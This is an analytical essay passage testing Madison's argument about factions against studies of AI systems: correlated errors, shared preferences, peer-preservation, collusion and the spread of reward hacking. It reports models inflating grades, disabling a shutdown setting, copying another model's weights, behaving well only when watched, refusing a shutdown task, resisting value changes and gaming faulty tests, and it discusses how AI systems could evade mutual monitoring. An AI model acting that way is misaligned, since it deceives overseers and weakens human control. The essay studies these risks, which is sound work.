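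Counting models can mislead in the same way. Suppose four companies each have one model, and the models do 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all AI work. Economists measure concentration by squaring the shares and adding them up, which gives 0.30 here. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of 3.3, meaning the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 companies of equal size. If a thousand tiny companies replace the smallest one and split its 10% evenly, the number of models rises from 4 to 1,003, but the effective number rises only to 3.4.

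In the real market too, a few companies supply most of the AI that people use. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve leading models, ten from Anthropic and OpenAI and the other two from Google and xAI. This sample gives some idea of how few companies train models at that level, though it doesn't measure market share.

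### The 2020 argument over homogeneous AI

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated whether advanced AI systems would be homogeneous, with much the same design and training. Those who expected homogeneity pointed out that competing machines of any period tend to look alike, because a design that falls clearly behind soon disappears. Almost all the fighter planes of the First World War were biplanes with cloth-covered frames, and those of the Second were mostly metal monoplanes.

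Sceptics replied that the degree of similarity depends on what one compares. Fighter planes resemble each other, but vehicles in general don't, and AI systems built for different jobs might differ as much as trucks and ships. A problem also sometimes has two good solutions. The Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb because nobody knew which would work, and both did. The other side answered that rival powers would each need the whole range of specialised systems, so each system would still resemble its counterparts.

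Both sides thought it mattered how alike AI systems are. If the systems are alike and one is misaligned, the others probably are too, and they may coordinate easily. If they differ, one system's failure can warn people before the rest fail, and the other systems may be unable to understand the misaligned one or work with it.

The researchers also disagreed about what happens when training goes wrong. Some expected the resulting goals to be more or less random, so misaligned systems would seldom share them. Others expected training to favour the same simple substitutes for what developers want. If two companies reward answers that users rate highly, for example, both may end up with models that flatter users. If this second view is right, it weakens Madison's argument, because separate companies could make the same mistake without copying each other.

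Since then, the leading companies have mostly built large language models, which first learn to predict text from vast and overlapping collections of writing and are then trained further to make them useful. The homogeneity side was largely right about design. But a shared design doesn't by itself create a common cause, just as the Messerschmitt 109 and the Spitfire were similar aircraft that fought on opposite sides.

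### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies were independent, their errors should mostly differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the Hugging Face leaderboard, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042. Accurate models will agree on right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

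On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face they agreed on 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher with one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, but only about 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared company mattered more than accuracy.

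Random choice is a low standard, however, because question writers include wrong answers that look plausible, and people fall for the same ones. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models that both give the right answer would be counted as making the same error. This could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are also modified versions of the same few originals. But none of this easily explains why Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

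Shared errors can have large effects even when AI systems have no shared aim. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the 20th power). Part of this difference is reasonable, because competent recruiters should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But applying to many firms protects an applicant whom the models misjudge much less than it would if the firms ranked applicants independently.

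The same study found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Shared mistakes alone can produce what looks like favouritism between AI systems, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right.

### Do they give the same answers?

AI models could in principle differ a great deal on the many questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then used those numbers to calculate how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o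 used some of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

The study's reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one request will score far above that, because they share a subject and a format. They found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The exact figure depended on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The lower end of the range for different models is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score.

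Some of the effect survived. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The critics also found that the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from fifteen newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 metaphors from 43 of the models in the original project. They dispute the claim that the answers form two clusters, river and weaver, because weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the older set. But one dominant answer with a few alternatives is hardly more reassuring for Madison's argument than two clusters would be.

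Neither study shows whether people's answers would be less alike. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did.

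The wording of a prompt also affects how similar the answers are. When the critics told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. If a change of wording can move answers this much, their similarity under one wording is weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. It is even weaker evidence about their interests, since two newspapers can use the same clichés and still support opposing candidates.

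### Do they want the same things?

Researchers try to measure a model's preferences by making it choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which they preferred. They then used the choices to calculate a score for each outcome, which economists call a utility.

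More capable models made more consistent choices and had more similar utilities, including across companies. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, but they did not test this. If they are right, the problem for Madison's argument grows over time, because the systems most able to oppress people would also have the most similar interests.

However, convergence creates a common faction only if the models converge on something unjust. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although some capable ones were exceptions. If models shared this aversion, it would protect people in the way Dahl thought shared norms protect minorities. It would protect them better if every model had it, so variety among models could make things worse by including a few that lack it.

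Other results were less reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. More capable models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values. This matters because systems with different goals could all want to avoid such changes. Mazeika and colleagues add that this preference doesn't show that current models actively resist change.

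These findings depend on the choices meaning the same thing outside the experiment. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They asked some questions without context and put the rest inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which ranked above owing it.

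The finer comparisons were much less stable. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and the highest rate was typically about two and a half times the lowest. The most alarming claims rest on preferences about human life and self-preservation, which were among the less stable. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

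This evidence partly supports Madison's argument, because it suggests that copies of one model doing different jobs may not act as a single interest. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers should evaluate a model as a diverse population instead of an individual. On its account, a model's weights set a centre, and the values it expresses vary around that centre with its context and reasoning. The copies would then resemble members of one party more than citizens chosen at random.

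But context can also push different models the same way. When choosing between countries, all five models in the study by Trhlik and colleagues shifted from their own averages towards poorer countries in the video script and towards richer ones when they had no task. So if a company gave millions of copies the same instructions, or if several companies gave their models similar jobs, the variety across contexts would offer little protection.

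The best evidence for Madison's argument comes from harder choices between values. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model had to favour one legitimate value over another. In one example, a manager with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. The researchers scored how far each of twelve models favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most models diverged in more than 70,000.

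The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because twelve models make 66 pairs and only one pair had to differ. The study also used requests designed to be difficult. Still, the differences followed a pattern. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's stressed emotional depth, and those of OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. Models from the same company also disagreed, including OpenAI models trained to follow the same published specification. So companies give their models different characters, and a single company's models may differ in character too.

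Most of the requests concerned ordinary work, so these disagreements don't show that the models would divide over human control. Models that disagree about cloud computing could still agree about shutdown. Madison's case would be stronger if models also split, in every context, on whether people should be able to retrain or stop AI systems. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured are evidence against such a split, but the results on context make it unclear how strong that evidence is.

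### Do they protect each other?

Having even exactly the same interests doesn't make people loyal to each other. Two merchants may both want lower taxes, but neither would risk anything to save the other's shop. In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would take a risk for another AI system. They gave a model a routine task, such as grading a second AI agent's work, and let it find out that the company would shut that agent down if it scored too low. The agent's work was bad enough to fail, so the model could save it only by cheating.

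In one study, AI models sometimes tried to protect another agent from being shut down. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), they inflated scores, edited a settings file to disable the shutdown, or copied the other agent's weights to a different server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that the instructions had never mentioned protecting the other agent.

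The researchers also varied the history between the two agents. Depending on the run, the records described the other agent as a trusted colleague (with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), a middling one (5.2) or an uncooperative one (2.1). Models protected trusted colleagues more than the others. This suggests that part of the motive is attachment to a particular partner, since a general loyalty to AI systems would apply equally to all three.

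An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. It found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but often of a different size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini with the same set-up, the results also differed from those it had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. The effect is real, but the figure for any one model may soon be out of date.

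The replication's most useful addition was a test with a human colleague. In runs with four of the models, the team replaced the second agent with an employee whom the company would fire for a low score, and kept everything else the same. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI agent, with no significant difference. This supports Madison's argument, because a model that bends the rules for any friendly colleague is not siding with AI systems against people. It may have learned from human writing that decent colleagues cover for each other.

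The comparison isn't exact, since losing a job is less serious than deletion, and a small difference might not show up in samples of this size. Even without any preference for their own kind, AI agents could protect AI systems much more often than people if they come to work mostly with other AI agents, because most of their trusted colleagues would then be AI systems. The effect on human oversight would be much the same as if they had such a preference.

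*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also examined whether the behaviour increases with ability. Across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), larger versions generally protected other models less, though unevenly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if loyalty among AI systems increased with intelligence, but larger models may also be better at recognising a test. Giving a model more time to reason increased one form of protection, copying another model's weights to safety, in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

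In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke the rules, its written reasoning identified the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so the behaviour was not always a mistake. Training may change the kind of misconduct more than the amount. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct was 16.3% after the first stage of instruction training and 15.1% at the end. Over the same period, copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is only one model, but it shows that a fall in one kind of misconduct can be misleading, because another kind may rise.

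Some models, especially Anthropic's, openly refused to take part because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is easier to deal with than a secret rescue, since people can give the task to someone else. But if every available model refused for the same reason, people would have trouble using AI systems to police one another, even if no model deceived anyone.

None of these experiments makes a model choose between AI systems in general and people in general. Potter's team has also worked on a forced choice between an AI colleague and a human partner, which is closer to the test Madison's argument needs. A stronger test would use models from several companies that had never worked together, and give each a chance to weaken people's control over all of them. The results would support Madison if the models divided by company, task or past dealings, or reported each other, but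 would count against him if models from rival companies consistently sided with each other against people and more capable models did so more often. Researchers would also have to repeat the test in many contexts, because a preference that appears only in a school essay is poor evidence of a faction.

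## Could AI systems act together more easily than citizens can?

Even if misaligned AI systems shared a motive to weaken people's control, they would still have to act together. Madison expected people to have trouble finding allies, communicating and trusting one another. Those difficulties come from slow travel and from people's inability to see into one another's minds, and AI systems may not have either limitation.

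### Finding allies and reaching them

A copy of an AI model has an advantage over Madison's scattered debtors, because it can consider what it would do and infer that other copies would probably do the same. The inference is imperfect, since a model's preferences shift with its task, but no citizen could learn as much about strangers by introspection. Copies might not even have to communicate, since many might respond in the same way to an event that reached them all, much as Hume feared that scattered people would support one leader without conferring. A model from another company is harder to predict, and a system would have to rely on conversation, past dealings or what people have published about that model.

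Distance barely hinders communication between AI systems, but the people who run them can isolate them more thoroughly than bad roads isolated the early American states. Many copies of a chatbot work in separate conversations, remember little afterwards and have no way to contact one another. A million such copies may be less able to conspire than the citizens of thirteen states with a postal service. But this isolation is weakening. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that models already interact in shared software projects, in marketplaces for AI agents and on social networks built for AI systems.

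Distrust is the most disputed of Madison's obstacles, because the argument about it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any person. He was thinking mainly of systems that answer questions. People could have some systems propose plans and others look for faults, and so get trustworthy answers without trusting any single system. The usual objection is that the systems would agree to deceive everyone.

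Drexler reprinted the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He wrote that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who can all communicate, deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's moves. It also helps if they know that the others know all this, and if they can succeed even when some refuse to take part. Collusion gets harder as the actors become more numerous and diverse and their roles more opposed. He thinks engineers have ordinary reasons to want the conditions that make collusion harder. Someone who needs a reliable answer will ask several different systems and then ask others to criticise the results, and any one critic might expose a deception.

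A simple example shows the effect of group size. Suppose a system gets a payoff of 9 if it joins a secret plan that succeeds, 5 if it reports the plan, and nothing if it joins and another system reports the plan. Joining is better than reporting only if the chance that everyone else keeps quiet is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the other members decide independently, each must be at least about 94% likely to keep quiet when there are ten of them, and at least about 99.4% likely when there are a hundred.

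This protection depends on one informer being able to ruin the plan. A voting majority can survive more defections. If 60 of 100 voters support an unjust law, it still passes after nine of them change sides. Distrust therefore restrains AI systems best while they are weak enough to need secrecy, and would restrain them much less if they could openly seize what they wanted.

Drexler's argument resembles Madison's, but Madison took the country's interests as he found them, whereas Drexler expects engineers to choose the interests of their AI systems. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, which is probably right. It doesn't follow that a market full of AI systems would resist collusion if nobody arranged it for that purpose.

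### Could capable systems verify each other?

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to make a deal among themselves, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that they could trust one another to keep it by reasoning about each other's code. This might spare them the distrust found among human accomplices, who can't see whether the others will keep their promises.

Suppose two programs play a game once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose the two programs are identical and each can read the other's code before playing. Each cooperates if the other's code matches its own and cheats otherwise, so both get 3. A programmer who replaced one of them with a different program would get at most 1, because the remaining program would cheat. Neither side therefore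 has a reason to change.

Yudkowsky thinks much more capable systems could do something similar without being identical. In his example, one system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains by approving, even if the designer never finds out what the checker wants. Having one system check the other would then not protect people. Yudkowsky argues that people could not join such deals because they can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligent systems.

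The argument answers Drexler only if verification works. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal a plan the way reading a short program does. Two identical copies could in principle compare their numbers, but two different models have no test that simple. A system would also have to know that the code it had inspected was the code that would act, and a system able to prove its sincerity might also be able to fake the proof. Yudkowsky allows for some of this, since he expects systems to reason about what each other's code probably is. Nobody can rule out that superintelligent systems would succeed, but the claim is about systems far more capable than those in any experiment so far.

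Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but he doubts that such systems could do enough to protect the world from the stronger ones that followed. Drexler thinks they could, by designing and testing defences. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems will be able to build those defences before they can bargain as a bloc.

The objection that copies of one model could collude doesn't depend on superintelligence. In the example of the secret plan, a system with a hundred independent accomplices needed each to be 99.4% reliable. If the hundred are copies that all make the same choice, it needs only a 56% chance that they will keep quiet. A copy may also reason that if it decides to inform on the others, they will decide to inform too, so it would gain no advantage. Drexler accepts that copies may support one another's deceptions, and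 says that people should sometimes count them as a single source of information. His argument then depends on the number of distinct models.

### Will coordination be cheap, and how soon?

*trade or merge?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), compares AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to make managers and staff serve the merged company's interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two systems could create a third to pursue their goals jointly. In one version, they would agree on its design, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down.

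The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful AI systems would respect people's property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that systems able to merge wouldn't need those laws. The post also argued that a system people can shut down or alter seemingly can't merge with one they can't, because the merged system would have to be both controllable and uncontrollable. Human control would then make it harder for AI systems to act together, and Dai worried that this would make controllable systems less competitive.

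Merging in this sense requires each system to have a goal that can be written down and combined with another, and nobody knows how to extract such a goal from a current model. Still, Dai's argument shows that AI systems might one day avoid distrust altogether, because a merged system, unlike a faction, has no separate members who could betray it.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economic effects of AI, agrees that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do. But he expects this ability to grow gradually, differ from system to system, and not follow automatically from intelligence. He argues that when people hand over control of the world to AI systems, the systems will coordinate only modestly better than humans and far from perfectly, so people don't have to solve the problem of a completely united bloc while they are still in charge. Barnett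 also expects law and trade to survive among agents with different goals and unequal power, because both usually take fewer resources than fighting.

Gradual change would give people time to notice that AI systems were combining more easily, and to reverse course. Critics correctly reply that a slow start doesn't prevent AI systems from acting as a single agent later, but Barnett's claim is about the period in which people can still respond. Copies are a bigger problem for his argument, because a company can go from a thousand copies of a model to a million as soon as it has the computers. Coordination among copies could therefore grow quickly even if cooperation between different models improved slowly.

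### Do more sellers mean less collusion?

Economists can measure coordination in a market by calculating the price that competition would produce and comparing it with the price sellers charge. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Each could gain for a while by undercutting the others, so each has to expect the others not to undercut.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratory experiments by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) confirmed that people collude less as the number of sellers rises, at least when sellers choose how much to produce. But Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that identical pricing programs, which learn by trial and error, reached high prices without communicating, and that this result held when the number of firms changed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025) found that language models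 also collude and may reach high prices sooner.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number and mix of sellers. Most sellers were copies of a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. In each round, each seller set a price, then received its own sales and profit figures and, in most conditions, its rivals' prices. The researchers instructed most sellers to value future profits highly ("patient" in the table). They ran each condition ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run.

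| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Never |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One language model, one trained trial-and-error program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
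| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Five sellers could not keep prices high, which is what Madison would have expected. Their written reasoning focused on the fear of being undercut, whereas groups of three wrote about matching one another. But three sellers charged more than two did, so adding a rival doesn't always lower prices. The table probably also overstates how much collusion declined. Every percentage is based on the same competitive price, although that price would normally fall as sellers were added, and the figure for five sellers is the lowest price offered in the final round.

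Differences in patience, information or method reduced collusion, but a difference in model size hardly affected the final price. The larger model set a high price early and kept it steady, and the smaller one learned to follow. In Madison's terms, the two models differed in strength but shared an interest. The result for mixed methods fits a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them.

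A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, gives less support to Drexler. Two patient sellers reached prices 57% above the competitive level. Making one of them short-sighted reduced this to 36%, and hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced it to 42%. Variety therefore removed 26% to 37% of the increase over the competitive price, compared with 55% to 68% with the DeepSeek model. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction that more capable systems would overcome their differences more easily, although two models and five runs per condition are too few to establish a trend. When the researchers told two patient sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell to about $1.04, close to cost.

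These sellers were following their owners' instructions to maximise profit. The experiments therefore measure how well AI systems coordinate against customers, and can't show whether they would coordinate against the people who run them. For ordinary pricing, at least, the results fit Barnett's view. AI sellers can collude without an agreement, but collusion gets harder as their number grows, as it does for people.

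### Agreement without a plan

A seller that keeps its price high gives up a quick profit. When AI systems give up nothing by agreeing, their large number seems to be hardly any obstacle to agreement. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which copies of one model met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. A pair gained points if its words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its most recent encounters, and nobody asked the group as a whole to agree.

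The groups nearly always settled on one word, and the outcome was more predictable in larger groups. With one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the model's preferred word 63% of the time at the smallest of four group sizes and every time at the largest. For large groups, the researchers simulated the agents using the models' recorded probabilities of choosing each word. The main exception was Meta's Llama, whose agents agreed less often in large groups on two of the word pairs.

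The agents settled on a common choice through a series of private encounters alone, without learning what the group as a whole preferred. But the rules rewarded every match, so no agent had a reason to hold out or to fear betrayal. The result is strong evidence that copies can find a shared convention, but hardly any evidence that they could carry out a risky plan.

In another experiment, agents could see what everyone thought, like citizens at a town meeting. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. For almost all of the nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions, the chance *P* of choosing the first position fitted one formula:

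*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the first position's lead, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the second to 1 if everyone holds the first. *β* measures conformity, *h* measures the model's own leaning, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first position 57% of the time. If nine in ten agents hold the second position, it chooses the first only 11% of the time, although its own leaning hasn't changed.

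A group like this can keep a position that it would have rejected if its members had started out evenly split. The researchers found this risk for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one run, 35 agents with fixed opinions joined a group of 50, converted it and left, and the group kept its new opinion. On a question where the model had a stronger leaning of its own, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

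In the earlier model of independent groups, adding groups made an unjust majority less likely, as long as each group would probably refuse to join it. Conformity undermines that result, because once most members have accepted something, the rest no longer decide independently. Conformity can also protect people, since a group that starts with a majority against some misconduct will tend to keep that majority.

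### Will a local flame spread?

Madison predicted in *Federalist 10* that factious leaders might kindle a flame in their own states but could not spread a "general conflagration" through the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how one kind of misconduct spreads through groups of AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct solution. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

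Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

The closest test of Madison's claim used 12 networks of 256 positions, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of only six neighbours, and none of that code was marked as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread from one position to much of the network without a leader urging it on. In a separate experiment,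 a chat message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference.

On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether the misconduct spread depended heavily on the task. Each agent could also cheat alone, without anyone's help or silence, so distrust could not have restrained the cheating. In Madison's terms, Vaid's experiments show how a motive, or at least a method, can become common through contact, but not that agents can carry out a plan that requires many of them at once.

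The agents in the networks were also all copies of one OpenAI model, which is the case least favourable to Madison's argument. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models that refuse to copy could stop cheating from spreading. If each cheater leads 1.5 others to cheat on average, cheating grows. But if models that never copy fill more than a third of the positions at random, that average falls below one and cheating dies out. Variety would help in this way, but people would have to know which models refuse to copy. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

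Goals can spread in a similar way. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted an agent with an unusual cause in a team of six and had it send ordinary messages to the others. Some causes were mostly harmless, such as the welfare of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI systems over people. Both kinds could spread, but the harmful ones usually spread less, and some models resisted them completely. Causes also spread much less when the planted agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other member. This partly supports Madison, since a message passed from one stranger to the next can be rejected at each step. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the threat real but currently limited.

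Easy communication also helps those who want to resist, as Madison recognised when he praised newspapers in 1791. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to the planted causes. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But a warning did much less once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. After the same message, 82% of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it showed no verdict.

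## Does the argument hold where power is not counted in votes?

Madison dismissed minority factions because the majority can outvote them. That works only where the losers accept the result, and he knew of exceptions, such as an armed third of the people conquering the rest. Among people, numbers and strength tend to go together, because one adult is roughly as strong as another, so the side with more voters would often win a fight too. AI systems differ much more in ability, they have no shared vote, and a strong one has no obvious reason to defer to a larger number of weak ones. A group's power depends on its skills and on the chips, money and access it controls.

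### When a minority is enough

Suppose each of several AI systems has an independent 10% chance of being willing to join a plan to disable people's control. If the plan needs more than half of them, adding systems makes success less likely, as adding interests does in Madison's argument. But if any three could carry out the plan, adding systems makes it more likely that at least three will be willing.

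| Number of systems | Chance of enough willing systems if the plan needs more than half | Chance if any three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 9% |
| 101 | Practically zero | 99.8% |

The model leaves out resistance. Among a hundred systems, more might attack, but more might also notice an attack and stop it. Which effect matters more depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Extra honest systems help a lot if they can repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it, and much less once someone has released a virus that spreads between people. Madison didn't have to consider this, because in a vote each "no" cancels one "yes".

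### Factions that can copy themselves

The factions Madison knew changed size slowly. Debtors who wanted to outnumber creditors had to persuade people or wait for a new generation to grow up. An AI system with access to enough chips can run more copies of itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are misaligned and double in number every week, while the other 900 stay as they are. After three weeks the misaligned systems are 800 of 1,700, or 47%. After four weeks they are 1,600 of 2,500, or 64%, and have become a majority without persuading any other system.

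Madison worried that a third of the voters might gain the upper hand by recruiting people too poor to vote. This is his closest parallel to an AI system copying itself. The recruits would have had their own interests and might have deserted, whereas an AI system's copies are likely to share most of its goals, even if their preferences shift somewhat with the task.

Copying also means that giving AI systems votes would not restore the republican principle. If each system had one vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies would win. If each model had one vote, someone would have to decide how different two models must be to count separately. Under either rule, a system strong enough to ignore the result could do so.

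Hardware is the main limit on copying. Every running copy needs chips and electricity, so while the supply is fixed, misaligned systems can multiply only by taking capacity from other users, who would probably notice. People who control data centres therefore have some control over the size of a faction. They would lose much of it if AI systems could earn money and rent chips, or if later models needed far fewer chips.

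### Could people unite in their own defence?

Among several AI powers, people would be one party and possibly the weakest. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle's classification of governments, which depends on how many rule and whether they rule for the common good, and concludes that a few competing AI powers would most likely form an oligarchy. This is weak evidence, because the paper's definition of that scenario already assumes that the competitors disregard everyone else's interests. But oligarchy describes the danger well. If people had nothing the AI powers needed, they would be like a member of a three-way bargain that has lost its vote, and their defeat could be permanent.

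People still own, make and power the hardware that AI systems need. If people acted together to defend themselves, that would mostly mean using this leverage early enough.

This is difficult because the owners are rivals. Suppose ten countries each run an AI system that earns its owner 10 units a year. Each system also does 2 units of harm a year to each of the ten countries, including its owner, by adding to the risk that people lose control. A country that switched off its system would give up 10 units and avoid only 2 units of harm, so it keeps the system running. All ten do the same, and each gains 10 units but suffers 20 units of harm. An agreement to stop would benefit them all, but each would have to be able to check that the others were complying. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, and here it weakens the potential victims.

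People also need to know that others share their alarm. Madison warned in 1791 that the public's real opinion is easier to counterfeit in a large country, and AI systems now select or write much of what people read. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that these systems shape public understanding faster than governments can respond. They add that organisations rebuild their procedures around an AI system, which makes removing it disruptive. People might therefore agree that a system is dangerous and still hesitate to switch it off.

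In one of their examples, defensive concert succeeded. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled because of COVID-19. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government abandoned it and used teachers' assessments. But this was an easy case, because the victims all learned of the harm when they got their grades, and the algorithm had no way to resist.

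### A constitution for AI systems

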